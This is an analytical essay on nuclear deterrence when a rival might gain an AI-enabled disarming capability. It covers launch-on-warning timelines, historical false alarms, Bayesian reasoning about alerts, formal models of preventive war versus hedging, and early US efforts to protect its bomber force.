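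Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear states not on the list. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would retaliate "automatically", which suggests a position opposite to that of the listed states, but it did not say that a machine would make the decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear states to sign a binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own laws. They expect such a ban to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify. They favour it anyway, because a government would face worse consequences for breaking a formal promise.

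## Is launching on warning a cheaper hedge?

A hedge protects a state against a rival's possible future capability without attacking the rival. Launching on warning looks like a cheap hedge for a state that already has good sensors and keeps its missiles on alert, but it requires the state's leaders to judge an alarm within minutes.

### From the first signal to the order

Satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and radars pick up the missile later in flight. According to Welna (2017), a radio journalist who interviewed Bruce Blair, an American early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether the signal is real. If the team reports an attack, officers set up an emergency conference with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders.

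According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the commanders then explain the apparent attack and the possible responses. The president can choose from a book of prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". To prove that the order is genuine, the president uses codes on a card called the "biscuit". No one else has to agree before the Pentagon and US Strategic Command pass the order to the crews.

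The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the American launch procedure takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. Land-based missiles also need time to climb away from the explosions over their silos. In 1975 RAND estimated that they would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, according to a document published by the National Security Archive (2019). Subtracting these times from the flight time of the incoming missiles shows roughly how much time is left.

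| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Early-warning team checks the signal | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| American silo missiles launch and reach high altitude | About 7 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| Left for detecting the launch, briefing the president and deciding | About 20 minutes | About 5 minutes |

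The president would have only part of the time in the last row. Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have 10 minutes at most, even for missiles that take half an hour to arrive. If a submarine fired from close by, the president might have a minute or two, or no time at all.

### Why a vulnerable state wants the option

The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, studied this time pressure at the request of Congress. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) found that leaders would feel pressure to launch early if they had warning of an attack on some of their weapons, could not move those weapons to safety, and still had time to fire them. All three conditions apply to missiles in silos, but bombers can take off and wait, and submarines at sea can try to evade an attacker.

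The pressure also depends on how much the state needs the threatened missiles. The United States could lose many of its silos and still retaliate from submarines, so Chambers and colleagues think a president would feel strong pressure only during a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. A state with few submarines, or one that believed a rival's AI had found them, would need its silo missiles much more.

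In 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed that sensors able to detect Soviet launches would give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The first warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. By 1968 Soviet submarines could threaten American silos, and an official history of Strategic Air Command suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer". The Carter and Reagan administrations later added the option to American war plans.

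Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option to launch on warning, because an attacker who might find the silos empty has less reason to strike. They also recommend making forces and communications more survivable, so that a president is less likely to need it. Critics want the United States to give up prompt launch, since a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. The critics have a strong case as long as American submarines stay hidden, but a country without such submarines would lose more by giving up prompt launch.

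### American, Russian and Chinese policy

The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning, but successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. Hays writes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first nuclear explosions, or ride out the whole attack.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, permits but does not require the use of nuclear weapons when Russia has reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, written in the late 1990s, describes a command system built for launch on warning, which was supposed to obtain authorization from the president, the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff within 10 minutes. This conflicts with Khromov's account, in which Soviet leaders would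 have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Both accounts could be partly right, since armed forces can practise a fast launch that their leaders do not intend to rely on.

China is changing the most. It long kept a small arsenal for retaliation, and it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The US Department of Defense's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", similar to launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alert.

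China also appears to be practising the launch itself. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, and the Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles intended for launch on warning. It also reports malfunctioning lids on some silos, which it links to corruption.

The missiles in most of those silos probably carry no nuclear warheads in peacetime. Kristensen (2026), who tracks the world's nuclear arsenals, estimates that China had only about 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026 and kept most of the rest in storage, though he considers the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, China could not launch most of its silo missiles on warning unless it had already installed their warheads during a crisis.

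China has not confirmed the Pentagon's assessment, even in a recent white paper, according to Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is "likely adopting" the posture, but says it is unclear how much evidence of an attack China would require or who could order the launch. China could argue that launching while enemy missiles are in the air keeps its promise not to strike first, but if the warning were false, China would have started the nuclear war.

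Launching on warning is not especially cheap for China, which has had to build satellites, radars and silos. To make full use of them, it would also have to give up the safety of keeping its warheads in storage.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had accidentally fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. Officers held a threat assessment conference but did not move to the next stage, a missile attack conference. The satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles, and the officers concluded in less than ten minutes that the alarm was false.

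On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show another Soviet attack. The number of missiles kept changing for no apparent reason, and the sensors again detected no missiles. Officers recognized the error within minutes, but the same fault caused a further false alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported within minutes that the alarm was false. He thought the United States would not start a war with only the five missiles on his screen, but he could not be sure until enough time had passed for Soviet radars to detect them and the radars had detected nothing.

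The alarm of 25 January 1995 went further up the chain of command. Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and reported it as an unidentified missile. The general on duty alerted the country's leaders, perhaps because a single missile could disable Russian communications with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. The alert activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who followed the rocket on their terminals and held an emergency teleconference. Russian strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness. After about eight minutes the Russians realized their mistake. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this was perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding whether to launch, though Russian officials later said that the West had exaggerated the incident.

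A common safeguard, called dual phenomenology, requires two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars, to detect the same attack. It would help against an error like the one in 1983, when only the satellites reported missiles. But Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that it cannot prevent faults elsewhere in the network, such as the bad chip in 1980. It also doesn't help if both sensors correctly detect a missile that is not part of a nuclear attack.

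Chambers and colleagues are somewhat reassured that officers identified every past false missile warning before a president had to decide whether to launch. But the Norwegian rocket was nearly an exception, and none of the four alarms happened during a war between nuclear powers. In calm periods, officers can usually resolve a minor alert before anyone has to act on it. Barrett argues that in a crisis, any minor alert still unexplained when the time to launch runs out would have to go to the country's leaders, so they would face more false alarms even if the sensors worked no worse.

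### What is the chance that an alarm is real?

The answer depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, as well as on the quality of the sensors. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The sensors detect 99 percent of attacks and give one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensors would detect 99. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm was real would be:

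99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 percent

Now suppose that leaders believe the chance of an attack that day is 1 percent. At that rate they would expect 100 attacks in 10,000 days. The sensors would detect 99 of them and give about one false alarm:

99 ÷ (99 + 1) = 99 percent

The sensors are the same in both cases, and only the leaders' belief has changed. If the true chance of an attack that day is still one in a million, an alarm that looks 99 percent certain to be real is about 99 percent likely to be false. Even leaders who are much less frightened, and put the day's chance at one in 10,000, would be misled into thinking an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

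These numbers are only an illustration. The American system gave at least three serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, a much higher rate than one in 27 years.

Officers already make a rough version of this calculation. According to Chambers and colleagues, they consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is false. This makes them sceptical of alarms in calm times but more likely to believe them in a crisis.

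Fear of an AI-enabled attack could push leaders from the first calculation towards the second. If they think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they have a new reason to expect an attack. A peaceful border would not reassure them much, because a rival whose AI had already located their launchers might need few visible preparations. The absence of evidence would not reassure them either if Rehman is right that a superintelligence could leave no physical trace. They might also worry that the rival expected them to attack its AI program and planned to strike first.

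Leaders who fear that an AI could disarm them should also fear that someone could use AI to fake a warning, so they should trust their sensors less. Chambers and colleagues warn that hackers could put false information into a missile warning system. Suppose leaders still think that the chance of an attack is 1 percent, but hacking has raised the false-alarm rate to one every 100 days. In 10,000 days there would be 99 real alarms and 99 false ones, so only half the alarms would be real. A rival would have little reason to provoke a launch against itself, but a third party might have one, or the rival might set off an alarm by accident while exploring the network.

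A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose both sensors have the accuracy in the original example and both must report an attack. They would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even if the daily chance of attack were one in a million, a joint alarm would be about 99 percent likely to be real. Most of this benefit would disappear if a single fault or hacker could affect both sensors.

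### Does it work against an AI-enabled attack?

Launching on warning helps if the rival finishes its attack with ballistic missiles. An AI might find a state's submarines and mobile launchers, but the rival would still have to destroy the silos. If the rival fired hundreds of missiles at them, working sensors should detect the launches. The state could then launch its silo-based missiles before the rival's arrived, but they would still have to get past the rival's defences.

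Launching on warning offers no protection against covert sabotage, because there would be no missile launch to detect. It is also poorly suited to cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than the ballistic missiles that warning sensors were built to see. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that Chinese military writers discuss detecting cruise missiles and bombers in order to shoot them down, not to trigger nuclear retaliation. Ballistic missile warning has gaps too. The United States closed two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly in orbit and could approach from the south.

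A rival could also blind the sensors before attacking. John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called American warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". China has missiles that can destroy satellites in low orbit, and the Department of Defense thinks China probably intends to build others that can reach every orbit. China also has jammers and lasers that can disrupt satellites without destroying them. The United States is responding by spreading its warning sensors among more satellites in several orbits.

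Losing a satellite would especially alarm a state that relies on launch on warning. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite that detects flares near American missile fields and then goes silent because debris has hit it. Russian officers would have to decide quickly whether the United States had launched missiles and sabotaged the satellite to hide them. A state prepared to ride out an attack could wait to find out, but one that relied on launch on warning might think it had to act before it lost its other sensors. An attacker that blinded such a state to prevent a launch could therefore provoke one.

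### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

Without AI, a president might have only ten minutes to decide whether to launch, so a few more would matter a great deal. AI could combine signals from many radars and satellites, detect missiles sooner, and recognize patterns that have caused false alarms. Hays argues that clearer data would give officials more time to confer and let more of them take part. A well-designed system might also keep tracking missiles after an attack destroyed some sensors. According to Richter and Tom, several Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time to decide.

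Combining the data can also remove a safeguard. If an AI merges satellite and radar signals into a single verdict, officers may no longer be able to tell whether both kinds of sensor detected the missile. One corrupted sensor could then influence the result without anyone noticing. Richter and Tom think officers short of time might accept a confident verdict from the AI instead of checking each sensor. People's tendency to trust automated systems too much, which Field described in pilots, makes this more likely.

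Leaders could also double-count evidence that an AI has already included in the percentage it reports. A system that had taken the political crisis into account might put the chance of an attack at 90 percent, when the sensor data alone would justify a much lower figure. Leaders might then become even more certain because of the same crisis.

The designers' priorities matter too. US Strategic Command accepts some false warnings in exchange for earlier alerts of attacks on forces and allies in a particular region, according to the Nautilus Institute's (2026) analysis of a declassified instruction. That makes sense when the warning only sends soldiers to a shelter, because a false alarm does them little harm. An AI trained with the same priorities would be dangerous in a system that prompted leaders to launch nuclear missiles.

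Chinese research gives some reason for concern about this. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing a real attack. They also report that a senior Rocket Force researcher received praise for removing security measures that slowed command. They conclude that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack independently. But their evidence comes from published research and textbooks, and China's launch rules are secret. Some Chinese experts do take false alarms seriously. In 2021, one wrote in the military's newspaper that the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 were an argument against automated retaliation.

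China or any other state could use AI without giving up independent checks. Richter and Tom suggest that one AI could assess only satellite data while another assessed only radar data, with officers comparing the results. This would take longer than producing a single combined assessment, and it would work only if the two systems did not share software or training data that could make them fail in the same way.

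## In theory, when does protecting an arsenal make a preventive attack unnecessary?

Launching on warning, hiding submarines and building a dead hand can each reduce the danger that a rival will disarm a state. They make a preventive attack unnecessary only if they leave the state better off than attacking would. To judge that, it helps to know why a state would start a preventive war.

### Why can't the two states make a deal?

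War damages both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to negotiate a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies commitment problems as one reason they may fight anyway. In a commitment problem, a deal would suit both sides, but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

Suppose one state is growing stronger than another. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it would promise not to exploit its future strength. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it can demand more. The declining state knows this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, sums up this reasoning as "better now than later" in *Preventive War*.

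In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. A rival that could disarm a nuclear state might never do so, because the threat alone could win it territory or political concessions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this reasoning to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to convince its rival that it will not abuse that advantage.

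Fearon also argues that a declining state would have no need to attack first if it could commit itself now to fight later instead of giving in, because its bargaining position would not weaken. Guaranteed retaliation provides part of that commitment. It makes a nuclear attack unattractive, so the threat of one is less believable. But a system like Perimeter would do nothing if the rival used AI to dominate world trade or win a conventional war. A state that mainly feared those losses might still want to attack, even if its arsenal were perfectly safe.

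### How large must the shift in power be?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a shift in power leads to war. He imagines two states dividing a stream of benefits over many periods. They will fight if:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state could expect to get by fighting, either now (time t) or one period later (t+1). M₂ is what the declining state could expect to get by fighting now. B is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one. War follows when the shift in power (the left side) is larger than what the two states save by staying at peace (the right side).

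The condition comes from the limits on what the rising state can believably offer. It can give the declining state everything now, but once it has grown stronger, it will accept no less than it could win by fighting. If what the declining state would get now and later under that offer is worth less than what it could get from a war now, it attacks.

In Powell's simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, they fight when:

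Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a preventive attack is worthwhile only if the rising state's chance of winning would otherwise increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

The simple argument against preventive war between nuclear powers assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. But a state that could disarm its opponent would escape most of the destruction. Suppose two nuclear powers are dividing benefits worth 100. In a war today, each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting would destroy half the benefits, so each can expect 25. Peace saves the other 50. If AI later allows the rising state to disarm its opponent, it can expect 90 from a war. That is 65 more than it can expect today, and the increase is larger than the 50 saved by peace. The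 declining state could keep at most 10 in a later settlement, so it prefers to fight now for an expected 25.

A hedge works by shrinking the shift. Suppose the declining state protects its arsenal well enough that a later war would still be very destructive, and the rising state could expect only 45 from it. The shift is then 20, and the declining state could keep as much as 55 without fighting, so it no longer has a reason to attack even though its rival still becomes stronger.

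If a war today would leave both states with nothing, peace saves all 100, and no shift in power can be larger than that. Attacking a rival that can still retaliate therefore makes sense only if the attacker expects the fighting to stay limited. Otherwise, the attack fits Bismarck's remark, quoted by Levy, that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death".

### Does the protection have to be perfect?

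A hedge can succeed even if a disarming strike would still probably work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Leaving aside a fixed cost, the strike is worthwhile only if:

πV > (1 − π)D

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, V is the value of winning, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. If D is ten times V, the attacker needs to be more than 91 percent sure of success. A hedge that lowered the chance of success from 95 to 85 percent would remove the incentive to strike, but lowering it from 99.9 to 95 percent would not be enough. A secret hedge, as Perimeter once was, would not change the attacker's calculation.

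Protecting an arsenal also reduces the pressure to strike first in a crisis. Powell shows that a large advantage from striking first works like a shift in power, because a state that waits gives its opponent the chance to use that advantage. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits in dispute, two states cannot sustain peace when each one's chance of winning is over 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if its opponent does. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer agreements that both sides would want to keep.

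### What if the rival's program is hidden?

The states in Powell's model can see a shift in power coming, but real governments often cannot. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, such as a nuclear weapons program, and not from economic growth alone. Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that a weapons program usually takes years to produce results, so a rival that can see it has time to attack before it is finished. A state that expects such an attack will not begin the program, so the threat of attack prevents a war.

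If the investment is hard to detect, a state may try to finish it in secret, and its rivals may attack because they suspect a program that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way.

Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival's program is harder to believe, so it is less likely to stop the rival from starting one.

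A state that protects its arsenal does not need to find the rival's AI program or prove that it exists. If its suspicions are wrong, it has spent money on protection but has not started a war. Hidden submarines would also protect it against several rivals at once, whereas bombing one country's laboratories would not stop another's program. But a government that is unsure what its rival is building may also be unsure what to protect against.

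### A simple model of striking and hedging

Powell's condition leaves out the cost of the hedge and the accidents it might cause. The following model is original and much simpler than his. It measures every loss as a fraction of what the state would lose if its rival disarmed it.

- **p** is the chance that the rival disarms the state if it does nothing.
- **s** and **h** are the shares of that risk that a strike and a hedge would remove.
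- **c** and **k** are the costs of the strike and the hedge.
- **a** is the chance that the hedge causes an accident, and **L** is the loss if it does.

The expected loss is p(1 − s) + c if the state strikes and p(1 − h) + k + aL if it hedges. Striking is therefore better when:

p(s − h) > c − k − aL

The left side is the extra protection that striking provides, and the right side is its extra cost. Suppose p = 0.3, s = 0.7, c = 0.2 and k = 0.01, and the hedge has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident twice as bad as losing the arsenal, so aL = 0.04.

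| Choice | Remaining risk | Cost, including accidents | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Strike | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Strong hedge (h = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Weak hedge (h = 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

With the strong hedge, striking adds 0.06 in protection and 0.15 in cost, so hedging is better. With the weak hedge, striking adds 0.18 in protection, more than the extra cost, so striking is better. The weak hedge is even worse than doing nothing, because its cost and accident risk outweigh its protection. Striking and hedging are equally good when the hedge removes 20 percent of the risk.

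The cost of striking, c, matters at least as much as the quality of the hedge. A strike that removes 70 percent of a 0.3 risk is worth at most 0.21. If the strike had a good chance of starting a nuclear war, c would be far higher than 0.21, and the state would do better to accept the risk than to attack, even without a hedge. Lower stakes also raise c, because it is measured relative to the loss from being disarmed. A state that settled its disputes with a rival would have less to lose from the rival's new strength. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) makes a similar point about trade barriers, which can make an attack less tempting by shrinking what the two states are fighting over.

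How much risk a hedge removes depends on how many ways the rival has to disarm the state. The rival could destroy the weapons, block the launch order or intercept the missiles, and any one of these might be enough. Suppose each has an 11 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The total risk is then about 30 percent, and a hedge that completely closed one route would reduce it to about 21 percent. That reduction of nearly a third is enough to make hedging better than striking in the example. But if an AI good enough to do one of these things could do all three, closing one route would remove almost none of the risk, and a dead hand might have no value as a hedge even if it worked perfectly.

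### Hedges that arrive too late

In the model, the hedge is ready from the start. Levy points out that a rapid shift in power leaves the declining state less time to build weapons, find allies or reach an agreement, which makes an attack more likely. In his example, Israel's leaders had more reason to attack Egypt after Czechoslovakia agreed to sell Egypt arms in 1955, partly because Israel had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States.

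A hedge can be worthwhile even if it might be late. In the example, the strong hedge is better than striking if it has more than a 40 percent chance of being ready in time, since 40 percent of 0.5 is the break-even value of 0.2. Netting and decoys would easily meet that standard, but a new submarine might take too long to build.

A strike may also give only temporary protection. Levy notes that if the target could rebuild within a few years, the benefit might not justify the risk. A government could use those years to finish a hedge, in which case the attack and the hedge would be complementary. But if it hedges first, the rival may be too strong to attack by the time the government learns that the hedge has failed.

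A hedge can also become more expensive. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which a state attacks because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In the example, the strong hedge loses its advantage if its total cost reaches 0.10, ten times the original figure.

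### Can a state do both?

Leaders can both strike and hedge. Suppose the two reduce the risk independently. With the strong hedge in place, the remaining risk is 0.15. A strike would remove 70 percent of that, or 0.105, which is less than the 0.20 of harm the strike would cause, so it is no longer worthwhile.

Sabotage is different because it involves smaller losses. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, finds that limited force can prevent a full preventive war by weakening the rising state. One of his examples is Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor. Suppose an act of sabotage removes 30 percent of the risk but adds a loss of 0.03. Combining it with the strong hedge reduces the total expected loss from 0.20 to 0.185. A strong hedge could therefore make a large attack pointless but still leave a state with good reason to keep sabotaging its rival. This holds only if the sabotage stays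 limited, and even a small chance that it starts a nuclear war could cancel the benefit.

### Who becomes bolder?

A hedge might make an attack more attractive by protecting the attacker from reprisals. The cost of a strike includes the risk of nuclear retaliation, and the rival might hesitate to retaliate if the attacker's own response were certain. In the example, striking becomes worthwhile again if the hedge lowers the cost of a strike from 0.20 to below 0.105.

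According to a related idea, the stability–instability paradox, two states that can destroy each other may each feel safer starting a smaller war because neither wants a nuclear one. Schram (2025) finds some qualified support for this idea in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. In his model, a conventional war between nuclear powers can become nuclear by accident, and the risk grows the longer the war lasts. A state may therefore avoid fighting altogether or try to win quickly with overwhelming force.

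Hedging should do little to embolden a state that already has a secure arsenal and only wants to keep it. Its rival already fears retaliation, so the hedge adds little protection if the state attacks today. Hedging would embolden a state more if its forces were vulnerable beforehand.

The rival could become bolder too. In *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020), a rising state decides how much to invest in its military without knowing whether its opponent will respond with limited force or war. If the opponent becomes better at using limited force, the rising state may expect that response instead of war and invest more, which sometimes leaves the opponent worse off. Schram suggests that Saddam Hussein took risks before the 2003 invasion partly because the United States had responded to his defiance in 1998 with only four days of bombing.

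A state known for hedging might likewise convince its rival that it will never attack, and the rival might then develop military AI more freely. But unlike limited bombing, a hedge that protects the arsenal also makes the rival's investment in it less useful. If the rival has nuclear weapons, it probably didn't find the threat of a full attack very convincing anyway.

### Accident losses outside the state

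A government deciding whether to hedge may count only its own country's losses, even though an accidental launch could kill millions of people elsewhere. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study a similar problem, in which states trade safety for speed while developing a dangerous technology, and a disaster affects every state equally, whichever one caused it. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a state a much better chance of winning.

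Hedges could spread in the same way. Suppose the rival copies the strong hedge, and accidents with the rival's system harm the first state as much as accidents with its own. The first state's expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.24, which is still lower than its expected loss from striking. Each government may therefore consider its own system worthwhile while ignoring the danger it poses to the other country. Counting everyone's losses would not necessarily favour a strike, though, because most of the people killed in a strike would also be foreigners.

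The accident risk also depends on the type of hedge. In Schram's 2025 model, automating launch decisions or leaving them to junior commanders raises the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange. A state that hid its submarines better would not add to that risk.

### Hedges that look like preparations for war

A rival may be unable to tell whether a state that disperses its launchers or shortens its launch procedures is protecting its weapons or preparing to use them. The state that hedges also has a commitment problem, because it cannot credibly promise to use its improved forces only for retaliation. Its rival might respond by speeding up its AI program or attacking first. In the example, the expected loss from the strong hedge is 0.09 lower than the expected loss from striking, so striking would become the better choice if the rival's reaction added more than 0.09 to the hedge's expected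 loss.

Some ways of guaranteeing retaliation threaten rivals less than others. A buried command post or a backup radio link helps a state retaliate but adds little to a surprise attack. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, is more worrying because Russia could also use it to strike first.

The rising state has a reason to accept hedges that only protect its opponent's arsenal. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own new strength, because this makes others less likely to attack it. Letting its opponent keep a secure arsenal would limit that strength in much the same way.

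Hedging may help a state learn what its rival wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) studies a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state is hostile. If the declining state responds with limited containment, short of war, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Friendly gestures from a rising state are then more believable, and the declining state is less likely to attack a rival that means no harm. Yoder's result is about containment, so it applies to protecting an arsenal only if the protection also reduces what a hostile rival could gain by hiding its intentions.

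## What did nuclear states do when they feared losing their deterrent?

The United States, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea have all feared that an enemy could destroy their nuclear weapons or kill the leaders who control them. All four responded mainly by protecting their weapons or their launch orders. None attacked the rival they feared, although American officials discussed doing so for years. Nuclear states have bombed nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons.

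### The United States: bombers, submarines and secret orders

In the early 1950s the United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, but it relied on bombers parked in the open at a few bases. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how well they would survive an atomic attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing the bombers by distance to their targets, supply costs and likely losses on the ground. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (RAND, 1956) concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any large retaliation, even if Soviet forces were weaker than American intelligence believed.

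Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the planned defences would be useless against a Soviet intercontinental missile, which would arrive with almost no warning. The National Security Council (1954), in a draft statement of basic policy, expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. It also worried that a technological breakthrough might convince Soviet leaders that they could destroy the United States and escape retaliation. Some writers now have much the same worry about AI.

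One option for the United States was to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, though American leaders often spoke of it cryptically because it conflicted with the ideal of never striking first. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy review from 1950, listed war as one of four options, along with isolation, existing policy and a faster military build-up, and recommended the build-up. In August of that year the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war to force the Soviet Union into peace, and the Truman administration disowned it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have thought, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF review of his work.

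American officials had several reasons to reject a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It might not have worked. According to Holloway, a military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. By 1954 the National Security Council saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power, an agreement or a large-scale war, and it considered starting such a war unacceptable to the United States and its allies. Some of the council's drafters added that Soviet leaders might strike first if they thought the United States was planning to. A later council report repeated the rejection and extended it to China.

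RAND raised the more practical objection that preventive war would not save the United States the cost of protecting its bombers, because the Soviet Union might strike while American forces were getting ready to attack.

RAND recommended about fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, faster take-offs, spare airfields and shelters for aircraft, which together would cost only about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. Less than $60 million was needed immediately, to start on the measures that would take longest. RAND did not think buying more bombers would solve the problem, since one bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern bombers on the ground.

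Over the next decade the United States protected its deterrent in several ways at once. It kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and from the early 1960s kept some in the air, armed with nuclear weapons. The first Polaris submarine began its first patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. Minuteman missiles in hardened silos followed in 1962. Submarines and silos cost far more than RAND's fifty measures, but they did not depend on getting bombers off the ground in time.

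The airborne alert had the most visible side effects. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another B-52, also carrying four, crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium, and the United States ended the flights after the second. By then it had dozens of missile submarines and no longer had much need for the flights.

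President Eisenhower also took steps to ensure that someone could order retaliation if he could not. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he expanded commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons without consulting him. In the mid-1950s he authorized them to use the weapons to defend American territory against air attack. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines for emergencies in which commanders had no time or means to consult higher authorities. The detailed instructions, which he revised until 1960, covered nuclear attacks on the United States and major attacks on large American forces abroad. A commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional Soviet invasion was overwhelming his troops. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president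 or a successor.

Eisenhower knew this was risky. He remarked that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority because of an accident or bad information. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would find out and try to expel American forces. The instructions could have done little to deter a Soviet attack, because outsiders did not learn of them until the early 1980s.

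The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gave the head of the bomber force instructions for when a nuclear attack had hit the United States and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs, a situation much like the one Perimeter's sensors are meant to detect. What he could do next is still secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gave similar instructions to the Atlantic commander and required him to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

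Orders written in advance can also be crude. According to History News Network, US orders under President Johnson called for retaliation against nearly the whole Sino-Soviet bloc if a Soviet surprise attack left the president missing. China could have suffered a nuclear attack in response to a Soviet one, even though the two countries were then bitter rivals.

### The Soviet Union: Cuba, then missiles on trucks

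In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could retaliate with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. His claim was probably true. Even a year later, the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles, which crews had to fuel before launch. The United States had several times as many, along with missile submarines and more than a thousand bombers.

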